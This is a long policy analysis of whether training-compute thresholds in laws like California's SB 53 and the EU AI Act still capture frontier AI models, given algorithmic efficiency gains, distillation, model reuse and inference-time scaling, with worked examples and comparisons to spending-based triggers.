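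The data don't establish that *a* has also risen sevenfold. Loss falls both when methods improve and when a developer uses more computation, and OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much computation each model took. Raschka said he would love to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis, which anyone estimating algorithmic efficiency would need.

The sudden fall may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power almost at once. If so, the fall is mostly OpenAI catching up and is weak evidence of how fast a 10^26 threshold is losing its meaning.

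Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes other limits. OpenAI used little test text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Loss also doesn't capture post-training, so GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar figures even though GPT-5.5 scores 21 points higher on Epoch AI's index.

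That index hasn't accelerated nearly as much as the loss data. Its highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Between February and June 2026 it rose from 156.2 to 162.5, or roughly 18 points a year, but the uncertainty in the individual scores is large enough to explain the difference. Loss and index points have no common unit, so the two trends don't contradict each other. Still, the loss curve isn't enough evidence that thresholds are suddenly failing several times faster than before.

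### How many models will cross the thresholds

Compute thresholds also lose meaning because more developers can afford to cross them. Kumar and Manning forecast that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Their forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 supports Sacks's argument. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

The same study's median forecast is that a relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would cover 14 to 16 models in each year from 2025 to 2028. The four-year total of about 60 is within the study's range for the fixed 10^26 threshold. The relative threshold's advantage is therefore that it would give the regulator a steady yearly workload, though it wouldn't necessarily cover fewer models in total by 2028.

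The forecast dates from April 2025 and is hard to check against what developers have since trained, because the major labs generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders have to infer it from clues such as prices and chip purchases, and their estimates can be badly off. Vladimir_Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit format, but now thinks that several of them were below 10^26. A tally based on his earlier estimates would have put those models above California's threshold instead of below it.

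If other developers have become as efficient as Anthropic, Kumar and Manning's forecast of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP may be too high. If they haven't, dozens of models could still exceed that threshold by 2028, and some would be weaker than Claude models that never reached it.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

The best evidence that this is already happening at the frontier comes from two Anthropic co-founders. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published his reply to Pachocki, and McCandlish, who works on safety as models scale up, posted about the same figures. Both reported that most of the year's Claude models, including some frontier models, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some considerably fewer. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

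Kaplan and McCandlish both attribute much of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms, and Kaplan says these have contributed more than extra compute. McCandlish expects capabilities to advance even faster as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much, IT之家 reported. He thinks regulators should consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single run. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

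McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he can't see their figures. If he is right, a compute threshold is least accurate for one of the companies a frontier law most needs to cover. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other companies. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to propose this, and publishing its own figures also gave competitors useful information.

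The disclosure doesn't give model names or individual totals, which a regulator would want, so nobody outside Anthropic can say which frontier models were below the threshold. Fable 5 was the only Claude model released in 2026, up to early August, to set a record on Epoch AI's index, and Vladimir_Nesov thinks it probably used more than 10^26 operations. Opus 5 scored within a point of Fable 5, well inside the margin of error, and he thinks Opus 5 may have been below the threshold. Anthropic may also have been using another measure of the frontier, such as performance on particular tasks, or referring to models it released later in the year.

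It matters which explanation is right, because if only the second-best models are below 10^26 operations, the threshold still covers the most capable model, though it misses others that are nearly as good. Vladimir_Nesov makes a similar point about backslashN's worry that a treaty based on monitoring large computing clusters may already be out of date. Suppose that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods available later in 2026 are three times as efficient. A developer would then still need 10^26 operations to match it. These figures are guesses, and if efficiency improves sixfold a year, matching it would take only a sixth as many operations a year later. But if they are roughly right, a compute threshold could still cover the most capable models today.

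We also can't use these figures to measure how fast efficiency is improving. For that, we would need the totals for both Anthropic's older and new models, and some way to compare their capabilities. A total below 10^26 is consistent with any of the rates in the table if Anthropic's starting total was low enough.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That can be true even if final training runs are small, because a company also needs chips to test ideas, most of which fail, and to serve its customers. The need for chips beyond the final run gives some support to a trigger based on total research spending.

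Anthropic hasn't published its accounting method in any detail either. The totals include post-training, but it's unclear which number format they assume or how they treat compute from one model that helps train another. Vladimir_Nesov raises the possibility that Opus 4.8 learned partly from another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. If so, its total might be below 10^26 only because it excludes the compute used to train Mythos.

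## Distillation, model reuse and what counts as training compute

If Opus 4.8 learned from Mythos 5, Anthropic used distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and notes that frontier labs routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. But compute thresholds work poorly for distilled models, because much of the student's ability comes from operations someone ran earlier to train the teacher.

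### How a student learns from a teacher

A developer collects questions, for example in mathematics or programming, and has the teacher model answer them. It discards the bad answers and trains the student model to reproduce the rest, token by token. The answers often include a reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before its conclusion, so the student trains on the method as well as the result. In the original form of distillation, the student also matched the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. A developer using a rival's model over the internet usually gets only the text and has to train on that.

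Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, split the computation into two parts:

- Generating the answers: 2 × N_teacher × D operations
- Training the student: 6 × N_student × D operations

N is a model's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the answers. The researchers applied this to a student model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. DeepSeek took a base model with 8 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and trained it on answers from its own R1-0528, which has 685 billion. If the answers totaled 600 million tokens, generating them took about 8.2 × 10^20 operations, and training the student on them took 2.9 × 10^19.

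| Model | Operations | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's student | 8.5 × 10^20 | 61.1% | 86% |
| Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | 62% | 76% |
| R1-0528, the teacher | 5.2 × 10^24 | 81% | 91.4% |

The student model came within about five points of its teacher in mathematics, but in science it scored 20 points below the teacher and did no better than Alibaba's version.

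Wani and colleagues conclude that distillation was over 2,000 times as compute-efficient as training the ordinary model. The comparison is misleading because DeepSeek's student started from a Qwen3 base model, and Alibaba had already done nearly all of the training in the second row. Adding the base model and the teacher brings the total to about 6.9 × 10^24 operations, roughly 8,000 times the figure in the first row. That first-row figure is a rough estimate. It assumes 750 tokens per answer, which is short for a reasoning trace, and treats R1-0528 as using all its parameters for every token, although this mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of them. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be about half a percent of the compute used to train the base model.

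Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs and doesn't require access to the teacher's parameters. Fine-tuning an open-weight model starts from that model's parameters and can use training data from any source. DeepSeek combined the two methods to train its student model. A third method, model expansion, adds new, untrained parameters to an existing model and trains the resulting larger model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects estimates that expansion saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train a model of the same size from scratch.

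### One student, six totals

Suppose a company called Hazel wants to release a small, capable model. It downloads an open-weight base model that another company, Birch, trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. Hazel has also trained a teacher model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which it keeps in-house. The teacher uses 1 × 10^25 operations to generate answers, most of which Hazel throws away. Failed attempts to train the student use 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and the successful attempt uses 0.5 × 10^25.

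| What counts toward the student's total | Operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| The successful run only | 0.5 × 10^25 | No |
| That run and the base model | 4.5 × 10^25 | No |
| That run, the base model and the generated answers | 5.5 × 10^25 | No |
| That run, the generated answers and the teacher's training | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus the failed runs | 11 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Everything | 15 × 10^25 | Yes |

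The highest total is thirty times the lowest for the same student model with the same abilities. That is a larger difference than five years of hardware progress would make at the rate assumed earlier.

### What SB 53 leaves open

SB 53 counts the original training run and the developer's later modifications, but someone else may have done the original run. Justin Curl, a law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, thinks the text seems to include the original run even then (*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, 2025). That would put Hazel's student at 4.5 × 10^25. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen models extensively and has more than $500 million in revenue. If it fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a large frontier developer, although its business is renting out homes.

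Airbnb might not know how much compute was used to train Qwen. Curl points out that Alibaba didn't disclose the amount, and outside estimates can be wrong by a lot. Wani and colleagues put the largest Qwen3 model at 5.1 × 10^25 operations, which matches a calculation that counts all 235 billion of its parameters. But the model uses only about 22 billion of them for each token, and with that number the same formula gives about 4.8 × 10^24, which would put the model below the EU's threshold instead of above it.

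Under the opposite reading, which ignores the base model's compute, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, could build on open-weight models and offer nearly frontier capability without being frontier developers. As a compromise, Curl suggests that California count the base model's compute but limit the law to companies with a substantial AI development business, so that it would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb.

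He also thinks California may need to count a teacher's compute, to stop a developer from training a large teacher and releasing only a small student. Counting it would put Hazel's student at 12.5 × 10^25 operations and bring Hazel under the law. If Hazel's teacher had taken more than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would already cover the company, even if it never released the teacher. But the student would still be exempt from the duties that apply model by model.

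### The European rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are much more specific. A provider generally counts all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to train any base model whose parameters it builds on and to generate any private synthetic data (training data produced by a model). If the provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It may leave out compute used for public synthetic data, for failed experiments that taught its staff something, and for training a teacher model. Hazel's student would come to 5.5 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Commission also counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally.

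Even above the threshold, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider, and takes on the duties, only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original model. A third of Birch's 4 × 10^25 is about 1.3 × 10^25. Hazel's successful run used far less than that. Including the compute used to generate answers brings the total to 1.5 × 10^25, so Hazel's status probably depends on whether that compute counts, even though Hazel discarded most of the answers.

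The exemption for teacher models also fits awkwardly with another passage, in which the Commission treats anything a provider does after the main pre-training run as further development of the same model. Technology's Legal Edge reads the guidelines as giving a distilled version the original's compute when deciding whether it is a general-purpose model. One way to reconcile the passages is that a small version may share the duties of a large model from the same provider, while a student model trained by an outside company would be judged on its own total compute. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

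### Counting everything except what is free

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose a stricter count that includes all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, including discarded work and the training of a teacher model. They call leaving out teacher models the "distillation loophole". Their example is the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, which leaves out the compute DeepSeek used for R1, one of the models V3 learned from. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with closing the loophole, but the final guidelines reopened it.

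They would exclude compute used only to reduce risks to society, so that developers aren't penalized for safety work. They would also exclude existing free resources, since records of how people made them are often poor and anyone can use them. Hazel would therefore count the compute for its teacher model but not for Birch's base model, for a total of 11 × 10^25. To stop Hazel from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as free, a regulator could count anything the company had released in the previous six months or so.

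Excluding free resources is reasonable for most developers, but it exempts the low-budget newcomer that a regulator might worry about most. If Dogwood starts from an open-weight base model and uses an open-weight teacher, almost nothing that went into its model counts. Casper and colleagues would also let either cost or compute trigger regulation on its own, whereas SB 1047 required both. They observe that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or whole families of models, because two versions of a model can be nearly identical.

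### Pistillo and Villalobos's repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos accept that a compute threshold will miss reused models, and they try to close this gap one method at a time. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines and had an American threshold of 10^26 operations in mind.

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the compute used for the original training. They estimate from published scaling laws that 14.4% more compute lowers a model's loss by about 2%, the smallest improvement they could confidently tell from noise. Counting all fine-tuning would be impractical, since the Hugging Face site alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. But fine-tuning DeepSeek's distilled model took only about 0.05% of its base model's training compute, even including the compute used to generate the answers it learned from,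 so it would not be counted under the 15% rule. The model still scored ten points higher in mathematics than Alibaba's version. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that small amounts of fine-tuning sometimes have large effects.

They offer two options for distillation. A law could cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Or it could lower the threshold about tenfold for reused models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in Europe. The tenfold figure is an assumption based on students about a tenth the size of their teachers. The lower threshold makes sense only if the base model's training compute counts toward the student's total. Otherwise it would still be more than a thousand times too high to cover DeepSeek's student.

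Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the American threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 if regulators want to be cautious. They also propose adjusting for extra computation when people use a model.

They thought the burden on regulators would be light, because fewer than 20 organizations had trained a model above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024 and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. That argument is already weak, because Kumar and Manning expect many more such models by the end of 2028. Distillation also takes few resources. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a team of six built Orca, an early model distilled from OpenAI's models.

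The larger problem is that a regulator would have to know how a developer made its model before choosing the threshold. The regulator also couldn't rely on cloud companies to check the total. The company hosting Hazel's successful run can count 0.5 × 10^25 operations, but it can't see the teacher model, the base model's history or the discarded answers. A law that counts those too would depend on the developer's own records, much as a spending trigger does.

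### The same companies under a spending trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger is easy to apply to Hazel. The company's yearly research spending includes the teacher, the failed runs and the discarded answers, so nobody has to decide which of them belongs to which model. Birch's base model doesn't count because Hazel paid nothing for it. Airbnb would be exempt unless it spent $1 billion in a year on general-purpose AI research. The revenue test makes Airbnb a *large* frontier developer under SB 53, so this example favors research spending over revenue as a measure of size. Curl's compromise is also a developer-level condition, added because the compute count alone gave a silly result.

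Dogwood is a harder case. Suppose it spends $30 million fine-tuning an open-weight base model on answers it bought from Alder, and the result is nearly as capable as Alder's own model. Dogwood's spending, revenue and compute are all too low to trigger any of these laws, unless the base model alone is over the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos's first option would cover Dogwood if Alder's model were above the threshold. But Dogwood doesn't know how much compute Alder used, and the regulator doesn't know that Dogwood used Alder's answers. So a repaired compute threshold could cover Dogwood in principle, unlike a spending trigger, but the regulator would have trouble enforcing it.

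### Can students pass their teachers?

A developer-level trigger will continue to cover the frontier if distilled models cannot surpass the models they learn from, although it may miss dangerous models behind the frontier. It could miss frontier models too if distilled models that are cheap to train can surpass their teachers.

The DeepSeek student was behind its teacher in both subjects. An earlier student, built on Llama, was much further behind, scoring 49% in science against its teacher's 71.5% and 50.4% in mathematics against 79.8%. A better teacher doesn't necessarily help. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reviews evidence that small models can struggle to learn from stronger models' reasoning traces, and that a given student can have an optimal teacher size.

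In other methods, such as kickstarting, a student learns from teachers and from its own successes at the same time, so imitation doesn't limit how well it can perform. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an experiment in which such a student needed about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch without teachers. It eventually outperformed that agent by 42%, though this doesn't measure it against its teachers. In related work on reusing earlier agents, reuse cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 for matching the earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 for surpassing it. These experiments trained agents by reinforcement learning, not frontier language models. If the pattern holds more widely, catching up with an existing model takes far less compute than starting from scratch, but the saving is much smaller for a developer trying to surpass it.

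The owner of a teacher model can also make it harder to copy. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on records of Google's Gemini 3 Pro working through tasks on websites. The student completed 41.5% of the tasks in a standard test, but only 33.6% when the researchers removed Gemini's reasoning from the records. When they gave Gemini a larger thinking budget, the student completed 24.4%. The researchers suspect that more of Gemini's reasoning was then hidden and that the records contained only a summary of it.

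### The 2026 disputes

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in a joint advisory. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said it saved them considerable time and money. China dismissed the claims (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026) and later threatened countermeasures (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

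Suppose each of the 16 million alleged exchanges produced 1,000 tokens of training text. Training a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token on all that text would take about 4 × 10^21 operations. That is less than 0.05% of the EU's threshold, so a regulator who looked only at training compute would hardly notice it.

It is much less clear how much the students gained. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Measuring its contribution to a particular model would require comparing that model with a version trained without the American models' answers. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the agencies have an interest in protecting American technology, so their claims alone can't establish the size of the effect.

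The accused companies are also not much like Dogwood. Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies, and DeepSeek trained R1 itself before distilling it into smaller models. The disputes are better evidence that established developers use distillation to save money than that a start-up can reach the frontier almost entirely through distillation. But if a large developer saves enough this way, its research spending may also fall below $1 billion.

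Developer-level laws can still help in one way, by making the teacher's owner responsible for guarding it. A law that covers Alder could require it to look for mass copying and to limit how much reasoning its models reveal. That might stop Dogwood from getting Alder's answers, although Martindale reports that it is hard to stop companies from buying other people's conversations with a model. These measures would not work for an open-weight teacher, which Dogwood can run on its own computers.

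## Inference-time scaling and capability gained after training

Even if a law counted every operation that went into Dogwood's model, including those Alder used for the teacher, the total would leave out the computation used to run the model. Inference-time scaling means improving a trained model's performance by using more computation each time it runs. A model that is below a compute threshold when its training ends can therefore become more capable afterwards without adding to its training total.

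### How a finished model does better

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it generates, so the simplest way to give it more computation is to let it write more before it answers. It can then break a problem into steps, check results and go back when something fails. If it runs as an agent with tools such as a command line, it can also test its ideas and respond to errors.

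Another method is to ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 100 attempts it is over 99%. The method works only if the model has some chance of solving the problem and someone can recognize the right answer. Recognizing it is easy when the answer is a computer program that can be run against a good set of tests, and hard when it is a medical diagnosis.

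Developers can also have many copies work together, with one copy splitting up a large job and the others doing the pieces.

None of this changes the model's parameters, so none of it is training, and neither SB 53 nor the EU's threshold counts it.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, when many people expected a much larger successor to GPT-4. The announcement included two charts of o1's scores on a difficult mathematics competition, one against the amount of reinforcement learning and the other against the amount of inference. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's reading of the charts, reported in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. These readings are rough because OpenAI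 had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes.

Observers disagreed on whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, though the smaller o1-mini and o3-mini were probably below its compute threshold. Google and DeepSeek soon had reasoning models too. By February 2025, OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, and was charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most computation.

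It's hard to tell from this episode how much of the improvement came from thinking longer, because the reinforcement learning also made the models better. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the two effects for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7. He estimated how well it would have done with no more tokens than the earlier model he assumed it was built on. Sonnet 3.7 scored 34 points higher than the earlier model on hard mathematics problems, and he attributed 28 of those points, or 82% of the gain, to reasoning up to 30 times as long. The share was 63% for graduate-level science questions and 92% for competition mathematics.

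This comparison covers only one pair of models from one company, tested in subjects where reasoning helps a lot. If the pattern holds generally, a model's training compute total includes the reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason at length, but leaves out the inference compute that produces most of the gain.

### Where the gains level off

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same budget. These are averages for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026:

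| Test | Increase in token budget | Gain (percentage points) | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
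| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The software tests look flat partly because their usual budgets were already large. Success on them rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. The last column counts a success if any of the ten runs succeeds, which is useful in practice only if someone can pick out the right answer. This way of counting explains how HealthBench can gain 28 points from extra attempts and almost nothing from longer ones. Newer models generally did better at large budgets, so older results may understate what current models can do at those budgets.

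Gains are steadier on hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Another test simulates a network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in performance on two simulated attacks. But if every doubling adds the same amount, each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

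Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent does better by continuing to work on a problem or by repeatedly starting again. In *When Agents Slow Down*, they ran four agent systems on 14 open-ended problems for up to 100 million tokens and rated the solutions with Elo, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. An agent that keeps starting again gains 400 points each time its number of independent attempts grows tenfold. If one side makes ten such attempts and the other makes one, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best, so the first side's odds of winning are ten to one.

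The agents often improved faster than that at first, but in the pooled results all four were improving more slowly than that at the largest budgets. On one packing problem, three medium-length sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. The 400-point rule holds for weak and strong models alike, so we can't infer from it whether a weak model with many attempts can match a strong one.

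Evidence on smaller open-weight models suggests that the gains from extra inference are often limited. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics. Raising the model's token limit from 2,000 to 4,000 added 8.7 points, but raising it from 6,000 to 8,000 added only 3.6. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and concluded that extra inference can't solve problems beyond a model's underlying ability.

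The link between training compute and capability has been more stable in some subjects than in others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) uses results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pre-training. On four of six tests, estimates based on earlier models remained largely accurate for later ones. In mathematical reasoning, the score attainable with the same amount of pre-training kept rising.

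### Ord's argument about thresholds

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that inference-time scaling threatens the whole approach of regulating by training compute. Earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggested that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, in which one order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

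effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations. The smaller training run would fall below both California's and the EU's thresholds.

The argument applies to inference in deployment, when people use the finished model. Ord treats inference during training separately. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It played games against itself, using a long search through possible moves to choose each one, then trained its network to predict those choices, and repeated the process. The final network played at about the level of a human professional without any search. A language model might similarly improve by working at length on problems and then learning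 to reach the same answers directly.

This second kind of inference is less of a problem for a compute threshold, because SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and the European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Ord worries that a company could greatly improve its models internally before outsiders saw any of them.

To deal with deployment, Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. He acknowledges that this would make the law more complicated and its boundaries less clear. Training models to reason is now standard practice among frontier developers, so the extra condition exempts fewer models than it would have in 2024, and the proposal comes close to lowering the threshold for everyone.

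Ord is more cautious in his revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). He writes that inference may "complicate" compute thresholds, whereas the original described it as "breaking" them, and that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a further objection to Ord's reasoning. A model may use more tokens because it is doing a bigger job, just as a person would take longer over it. If the cost stays at the same fraction of what a human would charge, the improvement isn't inference scaling. Rising token use by the best models therefore doesn't show that a weaker model could match them by using more tokens.

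### One task and a million tasks

Suppose a company called Juniper trains a model with 40 billion parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's. An ordinary answer, 1,000 tokens long, takes 8 × 10^13 operations.

Running the model at 10,000 times that level takes 8 × 10^17 operations per task. At the chip rental price Heim and Koessler assumed for 2024, each task would cost about 56 cents if the chips worked as efficiently as in training. Chips are usually less efficient when generating text one token at a time, so the table assumes $1 per million tokens.

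| Inference per task | Tokens | Cost of one task | Cost of a million tasks | Equivalent training run by Ord's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | $0.001 | $1,000 | 10^24 |
| 100 times | 100,000 | $0.10 | $100,000 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 times | 10 million | $10 | $10 million | 6.3 × 10^26 |

Inference-time scaling is affordable with current systems. AISI's hacking runs, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 each on average and at most $60.

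The last column is much less certain. If we replace Ord's 0.7 with the ends of the range he cites, the bottom figure could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28. If Juniper's model stops improving after the first hundredfold increase, its figure never exceeds 2.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

### Counting computation at use

A law could also try to count inference compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considers counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model. Cloud companies would track each model's inference and report to a regulator when it exceeded the model's training compute by a set amount, unless the user was a trusted party. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also describes cloud companies as a useful point of control, because heavy inference may require their hardware and they could check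 who their customers are.

If each task used 10,000 times the ordinary inference compute, 1.25 million tasks would use as much compute as training Juniper's model did, so popular but harmless uses such as homework help could prompt an investigation. A single dangerous task would use less than a millionth of the training compute and would go unnoticed. Caputo acknowledges that dangerous uses may not take unusual amounts of compute, and that cloud companies would have to learn something about what their customers were doing. Ord objects that compute thresholds are meant to regulate dangerous objects, while a threshold that included inference would depend on how each person used them.

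*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found no existing regime that attaches a duty to inference. It compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order on AI and the UK's emerging code of practice, but didn't include SB 53.

Ansari then rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models. Fifteen use technology that is already commercial, meaning that a major provider runs something similar, though not necessarily well enough for a regulator to rely on. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a company that has a state's resources and runs models itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model. The ratings assume a commercial provider, so they don't apply to someone running an open-weight model at home. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen for models that need a closer look.

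### What this means for company-based triggers

Inference at scale takes a lot of chips and money, which supports a trigger based on company size. If Juniper handled a million of its $10 tasks every day, it would spend $3.65 billion a year on them, while its training compute stayed at 10^24 operations. Caputo expects companies with large computing resources to keep an advantage if inference scaling continues to work.

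Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger might still miss Juniper, because it counts spending on activities meant to develop or train advanced models, which arguably doesn't include answering customers' questions. Their alternative trigger, based on compute spending, could cover Juniper if the law defined compute broadly enough. A revenue trigger would also cover it if customers paid for the service. Juniper's case is therefore a reason to measure size by revenue rather than research spending, although Airbnb's was a reason to do the opposite.

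A small actor who needs a model for only one dangerous task doesn't have to serve millions of customers. Ord's revised report gives the example of someone seeking information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. If extra inference can make up for weaker training, more models become good enough for that purpose. At Juniper's prices, $100,000 would buy 10,000 tasks at the highest setting. A developer-level trigger wouldn't cover the user, who isn't a developer, and a company that had trained such a model but had few customers would be too small to meet a spending or revenue trigger.

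Hacking may be a more likely example than biological weapons, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't. Extra spending may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), models solved more hacking challenges as their budgets grew, but showed no meaningful improvement on a test of investigating security incidents.

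A task that is too expensive for a small actor may soon become affordable. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. On FrontierMath, scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with an OpenAI model from April 2025, but only 5 million with one from that December, at about a third of the cost. The decline could slow if models below a certain size prove too small for complex work.

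## Whether the largest spenders keep reaching new capabilities first

Falling costs help the largest companies as well as small ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger will keep covering the frontier as long as new capabilities appear first at companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research. That is likely if building a frontier model requires most of that spending, but doubtful if a company can build one for the cost of a single training run.

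### The final run and what comes before it

Besides the final training run, which produces the released model, a developer needs compute for experiments beforehand and for serving customers afterwards. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish every two weeks how they divide their compute among such uses. Their category of "capabilities" research includes experiments, data generation, training runs and the internal use of models for any of these. In their invented example, this category takes 64% of a company's compute, and serving customers takes about a fifth.

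Anthropic also spent most of its compute budget on research and development in the first half of 2026. Its filing to go public listed compute costs of $8.9 billion, and the company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

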